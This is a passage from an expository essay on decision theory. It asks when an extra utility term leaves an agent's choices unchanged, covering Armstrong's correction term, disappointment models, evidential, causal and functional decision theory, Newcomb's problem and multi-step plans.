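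Dispositions to choose include dispositions about options the agent does not have, which narrows the dispute. If the grieving Mr Smith would pay for a better surgeon and the indifferent one would not, a revealed-preference theorist who counts such dispositions can also say that their preferences differ. The two views fully disagree only when no choice, even a hypothetical one, could distinguish the functions, as when one function is the other plus a constant. In that case, the view that they are one function seems clearly right, since the zero point of utility is a convention.

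On either view, someone who only wants to predict whether the walker will take an umbrella can ignore the 100 units lost in rain. A friend choosing the date of the walk has to account for that loss, but can't infer it from whether the walker takes the umbrella.

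## Terms that are not utility functions in the usual sense

In most of the examples so far, v depended only on what happened, such as how the coin landed, which side the agent named, or whether the universe contained humans. Any such v could be some agent's utility function, but Armstrong noted that v does not have to be a utility function. The term he had in mind when he posted the result depends on what the agent believed before the coin landed, so it has no fixed value for a given outcome.

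### Classical utility functions

A *classical* utility function assigns a fixed number to each outcome. That number doesn't depend on how likely the agent thought the outcome was, which other acts were available, or the order in which the agent learned things. The agent uses probabilities only to average the utilities. In the umbrella problem, getting wet has utility 0 whether the forecast was for rain or sun.

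How people feel about an outcome often depends on what they expected. Bell (1985), in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, notes that most analyses of financial decisions treat equal sums of money as equally desirable, although $10,000 may please someone much more as the top prize in a lottery than as the lowest. In Bell's 1988 chapter of the same name, a $5,000 bonus delights an employee who expected nothing and disappoints one who expected $10,000. A function that assigns a single number to "$5,000" cannot represent both reactions.

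One can try to keep the classical form by describing outcomes more fully, for example as "$5,000 after expecting $10,000". This is enough for the proof that v is harmless, but it is hard to reconcile with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires the agent to rank every lottery over outcomes. One of those lotteries yields "$5,000 after expecting $10,000" with certainty, and nobody with accurate expectations could face it, because a person certain to get $5,000 expects $5,000.

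The proof requires only that v have an expectation given each act. For every act, there must be a list of possible outcomes, with a probability and a value of v for each. These values need not measure anything that anybody wants. They can depend on anything, including the agent's beliefs, the order in which it saw the evidence, a random number generator, or the acts it passed up, as regret does.

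### Armstrong's correction term

Suppose an agent knows some evidence e and then learns something new, f. Armstrong's *correction term* is its expected utility before the new evidence minus its expected utility after it:

T(e, f) = E(u | e) − E(u | e, f)

T equals the agent's expected utility before the news minus its expected utility after, so good news makes T negative and bad news makes it positive. An agent that has accepted the coin bet has an expected utility of 50. If the coin lands heads, expected utility drops to 0, so T = 50 − 0 = 50. If the coin lands tails, expected utility rises to 100, so T = 50 − 100 = −50.

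| | u | T | u + T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet, heads | 0 | +50 | 50 |
| Bet, tails | 100 | −50 | 50 |
| Sure payment, heads or tails | 49 | 0 | 49 |

If the agent bets, its total is now 50 however the coin lands, even though it still receives $0 or $100. The bet still beats the sure payment by one unit, so the agent still bets.

The correction also applies when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a friend glimpses the coin and gives a report of how it landed that is right 80% of the time. After a report of heads, the bet's expected utility is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so T is +30. After a report of tails, it is 80, so T is −30. The two reports are equally likely, so the average correction is again zero. The agent would get a further correction on seeing the coin itself, and these corrections can add up over a series of decisions.

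The compensation for changed values in *Proper value learning through indifference* is a term of this form.

### Why the correction averages zero

The average of T is zero because of the *law of total expectation*. An agent's expected utility now equals the average of what its expected utility will be after the evidence arrives, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is:

E(u | e) = the sum, over all possible f, of P(f | e) × E(u | e, f)

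To see why, write out each E(u | e, f) as a sum over outcomes of P(o | e, f) × u(o). Multiplying by P(f | e) turns P(o | e, f) into the probability that o and f both occur. Adding these up over every possible f gives P(o | e), since exactly one f will occur. That leaves the sum of P(o | e) × u(o), which is E(u | e). It follows that:

E(T | e) = E(u | e) − the sum of P(f | e) × E(u | e, f) = 0

For the bet, this is 50 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100) = 0. The evidence e can include the act the agent has chosen, so the result holds for each act separately. T therefore satisfies the weak version of the condition. It fails the strong version because betting changes T from a guaranteed 0 to either +50 or −50.

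Armstrong calls the law *conservation of expected evidence*, a name from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). LessWrong's entry on the principle also lists the name "law of iterated expectations". According to a reader's comment under Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016), the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls it Belief Reflection.

In Yudkowsky's version of the law, which covers probabilities, the average of what one will believe after looking must equal what one believes now. A high chance of weak evidence in one direction must therefore balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. If the coin landed tails 90% of the time, the bet would have an expected utility of 90. The correction would then be −10 for tails and +90 for heads, so the expected correction would be 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 90 = 0.

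The essay's example of reasoning that breaks the law comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. He wrote in 1631 that the accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt and a virtuous life as proof too, since witches try to appear virtuous. If an agent reasoned like this, T would not necessarily average zero. Suppose the agent would treat either report from the friend as a sign of tails and raise its estimate of the bet from 50 to 70. T would then be −20 for certain. If the agent foresaw this, it would value the bet at 50 − 20 = 30 and take the $49.

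E(u | e) must also account for what the agent will do with the evidence. If it can look at the coin before deciding, it will take the $49 on heads and bet on tails, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 100 = 74.5. The philosopher Brian Skyrms defines the value of choosing now as the expected utility of the best act on present evidence, here 50. He defines the value of an informed decision as the expected utility of the best act after each possible result, averaged over the results, here 74.5.

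For an agent that is going to look, T has to start from 74.5, which makes it +25.5 on heads and −25.5 on tails. Starting from 50 would make it +1 on heads and −50 on tails, averaging −24.5. Looking would then total 50, the same as betting blind, so the agent would give up nothing for information worth 24.5 units to it.

### One outcome, several corrections

In the table for the coin bet, T is +50 for heads and −50 for tails, but these values depend on the agent's expectations as well as the outcome. If the prize for tails goes up from $100 to $200, an agent that bets and sees heads still receives nothing, yet T is now +100 because the bet's expected utility was 100. If the prize stays at $100 and the agent thinks heads is 90% likely, T on heads is only +10. If the agent receives nothing after expecting nothing all along, T is 0.

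So T can be almost anything for an agent that ends up with $0. Economists call a utility like this *lottery-dependent*, because the number attached to a prize depends on the lottery it came from. *Disappointment Models* (Chauveau and Nalpas, 2010) places theories of disappointment in this class.

Giving an agent this term therefore requires a procedure that computes expectations as evidence comes in, rather than a number assigned to each outcome in advance. There are at least two ways to get the procedure wrong.

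### Counting the agent's own act as evidence

Armstrong required the evidence to be external, so the agent gets no correction for learning what it has done. Suppose we drop this requirement. Before deciding, the agent thinks it is equally likely to bet or to take the payment, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 49 = 49.5. If it decides to bet, its expected utility rises to 50, and T is −0.5. If it decides to take the payment, its expected utility falls to 49, and T is +0.5. Both acts now total 49.5, so the agent is indifferent.

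The particular numbers don't matter. If choosing act a counts as evidence, the total for a is:

E(u | a) + [E(u | e) − E(u | a)] = E(u | e)

The right-hand side no longer depends on the act, so every available act gets the same total, including one that leaves the agent with nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer one act over another.

A term that averages zero overall can still change how an agent ranks its acts. By the law of total expectation, T averages 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0 over the agent's uncertainty about what it will do. But the condition concerns the average of v *given each act*, which is −0.5 for the bet and +0.5 for the payment. This difference of 1 exactly cancels the bet's lead.

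The remedy is to include the act in what the agent already knows, so that T = E(u | e, a) − E(u | e, a, f). A receipt confirming that the agent placed the bet then produces no correction, because the first expectation is already conditioned on the bet.

### Computing the correction with someone else's probabilities

The second mistake is to compute T from beliefs that the agent does not share. Suppose a separate program, the estimator, computes T and assigns heads a probability of 60%, while the agent still assigns it 50%. The bet is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 under the estimator's probabilities, so T is 40 − 0 = +40 on heads and 40 − 100 = −60 on tails.

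This term averages 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0 under the estimator's probabilities, as it should, but 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 under the agent's. The agent therefore values the bet at 50 − 10 = 40 and takes the sure $49.

*Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, gives a general theorem about such disagreements. Suppose Anne and Bob start from different beliefs and will see the same evidence. Under certain conditions, Anne expects more informative evidence to bring Bob's estimate closer to her own starting estimate. Here the agent is Anne, with an estimate of 50, and the estimator is Bob, with 40. The agent expects the estimator's estimate to rise, and T makes a deduction for every such rise.

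Weaker evidence has a smaller effect in the same direction. If the estimator receives only the friend's report, its estimate of the bet moves from 40 to about 14 after "heads" and to about 73 after "tails". The agent considers the reports equally likely, so it expects the estimate to average 43.5 and T to average −3.5. That is enough to lower the bet's value to 46.5, below the sure payment.

When the evidence settles the outcome, u + T equals the estimator's original expectation for the act, whatever happens. The agent's own probabilities have no further effect, so it ranks the acts as the estimator would. In this bet, a small error by the estimator can change the agent's choice. If the estimator puts heads at 0.52, u + T for the bet is 48 and the agent declines. If it puts heads at 0.4, u + T is 60, and the agent would turn down a certain $55 to take the bet.

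### Disappointment and elation

Economists have studied terms much like T, but with the opposite sign, as a theory of human feelings. In Loomes and Sugden's *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty* (1986), a result that is worse than expected brings disappointment, which reduces its basic utility, and a better one brings elation, which adds to it. As Chauveau and Nalpas write it, the value of an act in this theory is:

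E(u) + E(D(u − E(u)))

Here D converts the gap between actual and expected utility, u − E(u), into elation or disappointment, with D(0) = 0. If D is the gap itself, the bet yields 0 − 50 = −50 on heads and 100 + 50 = 150 on tails. This term doubles the spread of results, whereas T removed it, but the average is 50 in both cases. Adding any fixed multiple of the gap leaves the average unchanged, because the gap averages zero under every act. T is the case where the multiple is −1. An agent whose reactions to news are proportional to the gap therefore makes the same choices however strong those reactions are.

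Now suppose falls count twice as much as rises. Heads brings a penalty of 100 and tails a bonus of 50, so the term averages −25 for the bet. It is still 0 for the sure payment, so the agent now prefers 49 to 25. Without the term, the bet leads by only 1, so counting falls just 1.04 times as heavily as rises would make the two options equal. Bell's chapter describes a very similar choice, in which a person swaps a 50–50 gamble on $0 or $2,000 for a certain $950 because doing so removes the possibility of disappointment. It adds that someone who enjoys the thrill of winning may do the opposite.

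The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin developed a related theory in which people compare results with their recent expectations. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007), total utility is the sum of *consumption utility*, which is utility in the classical sense, and *gain-loss utility*. The agent compares its result with each possible result instead of with the average. On heads, it compares $0 with equal chances of $0 and $100, which is an average loss of 50. On tails, it has an average gain of 50. If gain-loss utility has the same weight as consumption utility and losses count twice, the mean term is −25, as before.

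The two theories agree on this bet because it has only two results. Suppose instead that prizes of $0, $50 and $100 are equally likely. In Loomes and Sugden's theory, a person who wins $50 feels nothing, because $50 is the average. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the same person feels a gain relative to $0 and a more heavily weighted loss relative to $100. If losses count twice as much as gains, the term averages about −16.7 in the first theory and −22.2 in the second. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, prove that an agent whose preferences fit both theories, with gains and losses each counted at a constant rate, must maximise expected utility. They also confirm that Kőszegi and Rabin's formula reduces to expected utility in the linear case, where losses count the same as gains.

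The figure of −25 comes from one setting of the model, and a conventional estimate of loss aversion implies a larger effect. Under that estimate, losses weigh about twice as much as gains overall, with consumption utility included. If the two kinds of utility have equal weight, losses must then count three times as much as gains in the gain-loss part, since (1 + 3)/(1 + 1) = 2. The mean term becomes −50, and the bet is worth no more than a certain $0. Even a free one-in-ten chance of $100 has a value of −8, so the agent would turn it down.

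Kőszegi and Rabin admit that this may seem counterintuitive, but they cite a psychological discussion of a prisoner who is worse off with a small chance of release because it makes staying in prison harder to bear. Masatlioglu and Raymond show that, with equal weights, the formula avoids such results only if losses count at most twice as much as gains.

### What the agent expected beforehand

These calculations assume that the agent commits itself early enough for the choice to shape its expectations. If it decides at the last minute, its expectations are already in place. With losses counting twice, the options are then worth:

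| What the agent had expected | Bet | Sure payment |
|---|---|---|
| The sure payment | 26.5 | 49 |
| The bet | 25 | 22.5 |

An agent that had expected $49 takes it, but one that had expected to bet goes through with the bet, because it feels the $49 partly as the loss of a possible $100. The two rows have the same coin, prizes, acts and u, and differ only in the agent's earlier belief. No classical utility function could reverse the choice on that basis. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person who foresees both plans will choose the better one, which here is the sure payment, worth 49 compared with 25 for the bet.

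In their later paper, *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2009), utility comes from changes in belief about present and future consumption, and the agent's departures from its own plans count as news. The same feature made T cancel every difference between acts. Here the sign is reversed, so weighting all news equally would double the differences and leave the ranking unchanged. But Kőszegi and Rabin think that news about today probably matters more than news about tomorrow. Suppose someone has planned to spend $50 on each day, and news about tomorrow counts half as much. Moving a dollar to today brings a pleasant surprise now and only half as much disappointment about tomorrow, so the person overspends today. This can happen even if losses count no more than gains. A linear term can therefore change choices if the agent's own acts count as news and some news has more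 weight.

### Paying not to know

The 2009 model also makes utility depend on how information arrives. In the coin bet, assume again that losses count twice, and that news has its full effect as soon as it comes. If the agent only sees the coin, the mean gain-loss term is −25. If it hears the friend's report first, its expected utility rises or falls by 30, which contributes −15 on average. Seeing the coin afterwards confirms or reverses the report and adds another −16 on average. The total is −31, although the agent ends up with the same money and the same knowledge. It would give up as much as 6 units to avoid hearing the report. With T, or any other fixed multiple of the change in expected utility, the report would make no difference on average.

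The evidence for this prediction is indirect. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters that Kőszegi and Rabin discuss, people chose how much of $2 to stake on a lottery that usually lost. Those who saw the result of every round bet much less than those who saw only the combined result of three rounds. The first group could also change their bets more often, but Charles Bellemare and colleagues later separated the two factors and found that the frequency of feedback explained most of the difference. Kőszegi and Rabin knew of no study in which researchers asked people directly whether they disliked getting information piecemeal.

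If people do have such feelings, an observer may be able to detect something that bets could not reveal, such as the 1,000 units of utility Mr Smith would lose if his wife died. Suppose he gives her operation an even chance and reacts to news as in the last example, and the hospital offers him an early bulletin that is right 80% of the time. He would give up as much as 60 units to avoid hearing it, while a husband who did not care whether she lived would give up nothing. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that what a person would give up to get or avoid information can in principle show how much they care about an outcome they cannot affect. The observer would first have to know how strongly that person reacts to good and bad news.

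## What it means to be unable to influence a quantity

A quantity v is harmless if it has the same expected value given each available act. In the coin bet, it doesn't matter how we interpret "given", because betting neither affects the coin nor provides evidence about how it will land. But some acts are evidence about a quantity that they cannot affect. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat such a quantity as something it can influence, so v can be harmless under one theory but not under another.

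The strong version of the condition, on which v has the same value in each state under every act, has the same problem, because it depends on how the states are defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* both describe a student who decides not to study for an exam because, whether she is going to pass or fail, she would be better off without the effort. Let v be 10 if she passes and 0 if she fails. With "pass" and "fail" as the states, v has the same value in each state whether she studies or not, so it looks irrelevant to her choice. But on the textbook's figures, she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't, so studying raises E(v) from 2 to 9.

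Her mistake is to use states that depend on what she does. Everyone agrees that the states should be independent of the acts, but independence can be probabilistic or causal. Requiring probabilistic independence, so that learning which act the agent chose would not change the states' probabilities, gives evidential decision theory. Requiring causal independence, so that the act has no effect on which state obtains, gives causal decision theory.

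### Evidential and causal expectations

Evidential decision theory, in the standard form that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave it, uses ordinary conditional probabilities:

E(v | a) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of [P(o and a) / P(a)] × v(o)

The agent asks how likely each outcome is, given that it has chosen a. Any correlation between the act and the outcome counts, whatever its cause.

Causal decision theory holds fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Let k be a full description of the things outside the agent's causal influence. In a version due to David Lewis, the expectation is:

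E(v | do a) = the sum, over all k, of P(k) × v(a, k)

Here v(a, k) is the value of v if the agent does a and k holds, or its average value if v still depends partly on chance. The probability P(k) is the same for every act. So if k alone determines v, then v has the same causal expectation under every act, however good the act is as evidence about v.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1 bill, we should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a nearby stranger buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she took the $100 bill, we should conclude that she would have been poorer had she taken the $1 bill instead.

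In most everyday problems the two formulas agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree whenever the states are probabilistically independent of the acts and, where act and state together do not determine the outcome, both formulas use the same probabilities for the possible outcomes. The proof that adding v leaves the agent's choices unchanged works for both formulas, since it only regroups a weighted sum, as long as the agent evaluates u and v in the same way.

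Under some causal formulas, adding the same amount to every outcome may not raise the value of every act by that amount. Stalnaker proposed the earliest of these formulas in a 1972 letter (*Letter to David Lewis*, 1980). It weights each outcome by the probability that it would follow if the agent performed the act. Suppose nobody tosses the coin unless the agent bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it may then be true neither that the coin would land heads if tossed nor that it would land tails. The weights for the bet could therefore add up to less than 1, and adding 7 to every outcome would then add less than 7 to the bet's value. Lewis's formula avoids this because its weights are the probabilities of k, which always add up to 1.

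### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the two theories disagree is a puzzle invented by the physicist William Newcomb in 1960 and first published in Nozick (1969), *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed which the agent will do. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it guessed that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it guessed that the agent would take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and the agent knows all this.

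In this problem, let u be the $1,000 in the clear box, which the agent gets only by taking both boxes, and let v be whatever is in the closed box, which it gets either way.

| | E(u) | E(v), evidential | E(v), causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | 0 | 990,000 | p × 1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 10,000 | p × 1,000,000 |

In the last column, p is the agent's probability that the closed box is full. The predictor has already acted, so the agent cannot change what is in the box. On the causal reading, v is therefore irrelevant, and the agent should maximise u by taking both boxes. On the evidential reading, taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it is full. This choice raises E(v) by 980,000, far more than the 1,000 the agent gives up in u, so the agent should leave the clear box.

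If the predictor is right with probability R, the evidential gap in E(v) is (2R − 1) × 1,000,000, which exceeds 1,000 when R is above 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses this low threshold to argue that the problem is less fanciful than its reputation suggests. A predictor could plausibly beat 50.05% by grouping people by traits such as education and age, then predicting that each person will do what their group has usually done. Neal thinks many people would still take one box if the predictor were 60% accurate, whereas Nozick presumed everyone would take both.

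### Why take one box, and why take both?

People who take one box, or *one-boxers*, point out that they average $990,000 while two-boxers average $11,000, and that everybody can see this in advance. If getting money is the only goal, it seems perverse to call the poorer group rational.

Two-boxers reply that the comparison is unfair. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likens it to noticing that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, which is no reason to buy a business-class ticket. Nearly all the one-boxers had a full box in front of them, so they were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. Nearly all the two-boxers had an empty box, so they were choosing between $1,000 and nothing.

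Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reason, and that anyone is free to do that.

Lewis, himself a two-boxer, thought neither side could win this exchange. Two-boxers say the predictor reserved the riches for the irrational, and in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) Lewis asked whether one-boxers must at least admit that this is possible. They need not, because if a predictor announced a million for anyone it expected to act irrationally by the evidential standard, the announcement would make that act a strong sign of a million, and so rational by that standard. On the one-boxers' view, then, nobody can foresee that irrationality will pay, and Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

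Two-boxers have a better argument, which imagines a friend who wants the agent to do well and can see inside the closed box. The friend will want the agent to take both boxes if the closed one is empty, so that the agent leaves with something, and will still want this if it is full. The agent therefore knows what the fully informed friend would advise, and can act on it without being told.

A one-boxer can answer that the friend has information the agent lacks, and that an agent who could see the money should take both boxes. But this answer has the awkward implication that an agent should sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose the agent will see the contents unless it pays to keep them hidden. If it sees them, it will take both boxes, so on the evidential reading it expects only $11,000. If it doesn't, it can take one box and expect $990,000. Assuming the predictor is equally reliable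 in both cases, the agent should pay up to $979,000 not to look. A causal agent would pay nothing, since it will take both boxes either way.

*Two-boxing is irrational* instead attacks the two-boxers' goal. It argues that someone who has decided to take both boxes can justify the decision only by the aim of "getting more than I would if I were to one-box", and that this aim is not intelligible. That seems too quick, because the same aim leads people to pick up the $100 bill instead of the $1 bill, and nobody finds it unintelligible in that case.

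The two sides agree about what to do before the predictor makes its guess. If the agent could bind itself at that point to take one box, even a causal agent would do so, because the commitment would help cause the prediction. E(v) then differs between the acts on both readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but still irrational to take one box when the time comes.

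### A gene that causes both smoking and cancer

The evidential verdict is harder to accept in medical cases. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a taste for cigarettes and cancer. Smokers then get cancer more often than other people, even though quitting would not protect anyone.

Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, works through such a case. Enjoying a cigarette is worth 2 units and cancer costs 1,000. The smoker's probability of cancer is 0.74 conditional on smoking the cigarette and 0.26 conditional on refraining. Taking the pleasure as u and the cancer as v, the evidential calculation is:

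| | E(u) | E(v) | E(u + v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1.9 | −740 | about −738 |
| Refrain | 0.1 | −260 | about −260 |

Under evidential theory, applied in this way, the smoker should refrain. Under causal theory, the smoker should smoke, and v is left out of the decision because smoking can't change whether the smoker has the gene. Many people find the causal answer more natural in this case. By refraining, the smoker would give up some pleasure and avoid evidence of having the gene, but would not reduce the danger.

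Defenders of evidential theory reply that a real smoker would have better evidence. If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, the smoker can notice the desire and then learns nothing more about the gene by acting on it. The probability of cancer is then the same given either act, so is E(v), and evidential theory recommends smoking too. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the "tickle" of desire. It works only if the agent can detect whatever links the act to the gene.

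The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The classmates watching her clearly favour taking both boxes. She can infer that the predictor expects her to do the same and that the closed box is almost certainly empty. She learns nothing more from her own choice, so v is close to irrelevant on both readings and she should take both boxes. To preserve the conflict between the theories, Neal requires that nothing the agent knows about itself affects how accurate it thinks the prediction is, given its choice.

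### Influence through the decision procedure

Some people want to take one box and also smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is consistent, because the two cases differ even for a causal agent, which would gladly commit in advance to taking one box but would see no point in committing not to smoke. The predictor responds to a model of how the agent decides, while nothing about the decision affects the gene.

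Their *functional decision theory* treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other things may also be running or modelling. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7,336 the other almost certainly does too, because both outputs depend on the same sum. In the same way, a good prediction and the agent's later act both depend on what the agent's procedure recommends. The agent should therefore compare:

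E(v | do(the procedure outputs a))

This changes the output of the procedure along with everything that depends on it, including predictions, and holds the rest fixed. The three theories then treat v as follows:

| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | v matters: take one box | v is irrelevant: take both | v matters: take one box |
| Smoking gene, no tickle | v matters: refrain | v is irrelevant: smoke | v is irrelevant: smoke |

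On this view, an agent can even "influence" something it already has. Derek Parfit imagined a hitchhiker dying in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if the driver expects to be paid $1,000 in town. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Let v be $1,000,000 if the hitchhiker is rescued and 0 otherwise. Once the hitchhiker is in town, v is $1,000,000 whether or not it pays, so a hitchhiker who follows evidential or causal theory keeps the money. But such a hitchhiker has only a 1% chance of getting a lift. A hitchhiker who follows functional theory compares an E(v) of 990,000 for a procedure that pays with 10,000 for one that doesn't, so it pays.

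Critics think this confuses being a fortunate sort of agent with making a good choice. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, under functional decision theory it should still leave the $1,000. *On Functional Decision Theory* gives the orthodox answer that taking both boxes guarantees the agent $1,000 more, even though people who irrationally take one box usually end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares also have no general method for working out what would follow if a procedure that outputs "one box" had output "both" on the same input, which is logically impossible. They call discovering such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

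*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai had proposed earlier in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, also changes the option set. The agent chooses a complete mapping from possible observations to acts, instead of an act for its current observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the expected utility of a mapping f as the sum, over possible histories, of each history's weight under f times its utility. The agent calculates this before it considers any input, then follows the best mapping. For such an agent, v is harmless if it has the same expectation under every mapping. It is not enough for v to be equal across the acts available in town, as the hitchhiker's case shows.

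Causal theory may also recommend taking one box if the predictor works by simulating the agent's thoughts in full. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require this, and that if such a simulation is conscious, the agent could not tell whether it was the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If the agent considers the two possibilities equally likely and cares about the original's winnings either way, choosing one box raises the causal expectation of v by 500,000.

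### "Neglecting acausal trade"

These theories explain why Armstrong added the proviso "neglecting acausal trade" to his example of a v that varies only among universes without humans. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can only predict one another. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* notes that it is speculative, but an invented case shows how it could make v affect an agent's choices.

Suppose a human cares about ringed planets in universes without humans, and an alien engineer in one of them wants humans to build a certain monument. The engineer will make ten ringed planets if it predicts that the human will build the monument, and none otherwise. Its predictions are right 60% of the time. Building the monument lowers u by 1, and each ringed planet adds 1 to v. On the causal reading, building the monument is a waste because it has no effect on the engineer. On the evidential reading,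 E(v) is 6 if the human builds it and 4 if not, so the monument is worth the loss in u. A functional agent would agree if the engineer's prediction depends on a model of how the human decides. A human who cared only about u would not build it, so u and u + v are no longer equivalent.

Nobody knows of such an engineer, and a human would need a reason to expect this bargain rather than its opposite. If an engineer who rewards monuments is no more likely than one who punishes them to the same degree, the expectations cancel and adding v again leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Agents' beliefs about each other may also matter. *Anthropic Decision Theory* describes "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how an agent's own decision relates to other agents' decisions, and which come true if the agents hold them. If two agents expect their choices to match, that expectation may make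 them match, and then each has reason to consider a v that it could otherwise ignore.

### An objection under Armstrong's post

Armstrong wrote his proof with ordinary conditional probabilities. A reader commented that Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, would disapprove of conditioning directly on the bet, instead of on the counterfactual in which the agent takes it. Armstrong replied that he had not been looking at subtleties like that.

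The distinction makes no difference for the coin bet, because accepting the bet is not evidence about the coin. It can matter for his correction term T, which is expected utility before new evidence minus expected utility after it. For example, a causal agent in Newcomb's problem, whose utility is the total money it gets, might at first think it is equally likely to take one box or both. It then gives a probability of one half to the closed box being full. Taking only the closed box has an expected utility of 500,000 and taking both has 501,000, so the agent takes both.

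If a correction T is added when the closed box opens, and its starting expectation is computed by conditioning on the act, that expectation is 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both. T offsets any later departure from this expectation, so these become the agent's totals whatever the box contains, and the agent takes one box. The agent's causal expectation of T is +490,000 for one box and −490,000 for both. A correction that started from 500,000 and 501,000 instead would average zero for each act and leave the choice unchanged.

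### Three kinds of independence

Three claims about v are easily confused: that the agent's acts do not affect it, that it is probabilistically independent of the act, and that it has the same expectation under every act. The first can be true when the second is false, as with the million in Newcomb's problem. The second can also be true when the first is false because, as Stalnaker noted, an act's effect on a quantity and its value as evidence about that quantity may be opposed and cancel out.

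Suppose, for example, that a vitamin halves everyone's risk of an illness, and that the people who take it are exactly those who are prone to the illness without knowing it. Without the vitamin, prone people would have a 40% risk and other people have a 20% risk, so those who take it and those who don't both fall ill 20% of the time. Let v be −100 if the agent falls ill and 0 otherwise. On the evidential reading, E(v) is −20 for both acts, so this time the evidential agent is the one who ignores v. On the causal reading, an agent who sees a 50% chance of being prone has an E(v) of −15 with the vitamin and −30 without it. If taking the vitamin lowers u by 1, the causal agent takes it and the evidential agent does not.

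| Quantity v | Unaffected by the act | Probabilistically independent of the act | Same evidential expectation | Same causal expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather on Neptune, when choosing a bank account | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The million in Newcomb's problem | yes | no | no | yes |
| ±10 for naming heads or tails of a fair coin | no | yes | yes | yes |
| ±20 if the agent accepts the coin bet, otherwise 0 | no | no | yes | yes |
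| Illness, in the vitamin case | no | yes | yes | no |

Adding v leaves a causal agent's choices unchanged if the agent's acts do not affect v, and an evidential agent's choices unchanged if v is probabilistically independent of the agent's acts. Someone who doesn't know which theory the agent follows should add a term that meets both conditions. A payment that depends on a fair coin tossed after the agent has chosen meets both. The contents of a sealed envelope may fail the second if the person who filled it was guessing what the agent would choose.

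## Several decisions in a row

An agent that makes several decisions can influence v in a way that no single choice allows, because an early act may determine which choices it faces later. A *plan*, which reinforcement learning researchers call a *policy*, specifies an act for every decision point the agent might reach.

The earlier proof also applies to choosing between whole plans, so if v has the same expected value under every plan, adding v leaves their ranking unchanged. Checking every plan is hard, because ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 plans, and far more if the agent can respond to what it learns along the way. Checking one decision at a time is easier, but there is a wrong way to do it.

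### Working backwards

Suppose an agent chooses between the north and south offices on Monday, then chooses a task to do there on Tuesday. Let v be 500 if the agent spends Tuesday in the north office and 0 if it spends Tuesday in the south office. The agent can ignore v when choosing a task, because no task in either office changes v, but it can't ignore v when choosing an office, because v is 500 higher if it chooses north.

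The method for inferring goals from behaviour in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) has the same difficulty. A program learns from an expert's demonstrations how the expert ranks the acts available in each situation. The demonstrations don't show how good it is to be in that situation, so the program's scores may be off by an unknown amount that differs between situations. This error cancels when comparing acts within one situation, but over several decisions it can change which plan is best.

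The check at each decision point therefore has to count all of v that is still to come. This is easiest to do backwards:

1. At each final decision point, check that E(v) is the same for every act. Call the common value W.
2. Go back one decision. Each act leads to later decision points with certain probabilities, so its E(v) is the average of their W values. Check that this average is the same for every act, and call it W for the earlier point.
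3. Repeat until the first decision.

If every check succeeds, all plans give v the same expected value, W at the first decision, because W does not depend on the agent's later choices. In the office example, Tuesday's checks succeed, with W = 500 in the north and W = 0 in the south, but Monday's check fails.

### A bonus for every round

Let v be a constant bonus for each round of a process. If there are always ten rounds, a bonus of 2 adds 20 to every plan's total, so it doesn't change which plan is best. If the agent can prolong the process, the bonus rewards it for doing so.

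Suppose a robot in a maze receives a reward of −1 for each step until it gets out. It can leave by a route of 5 steps or one of 20.

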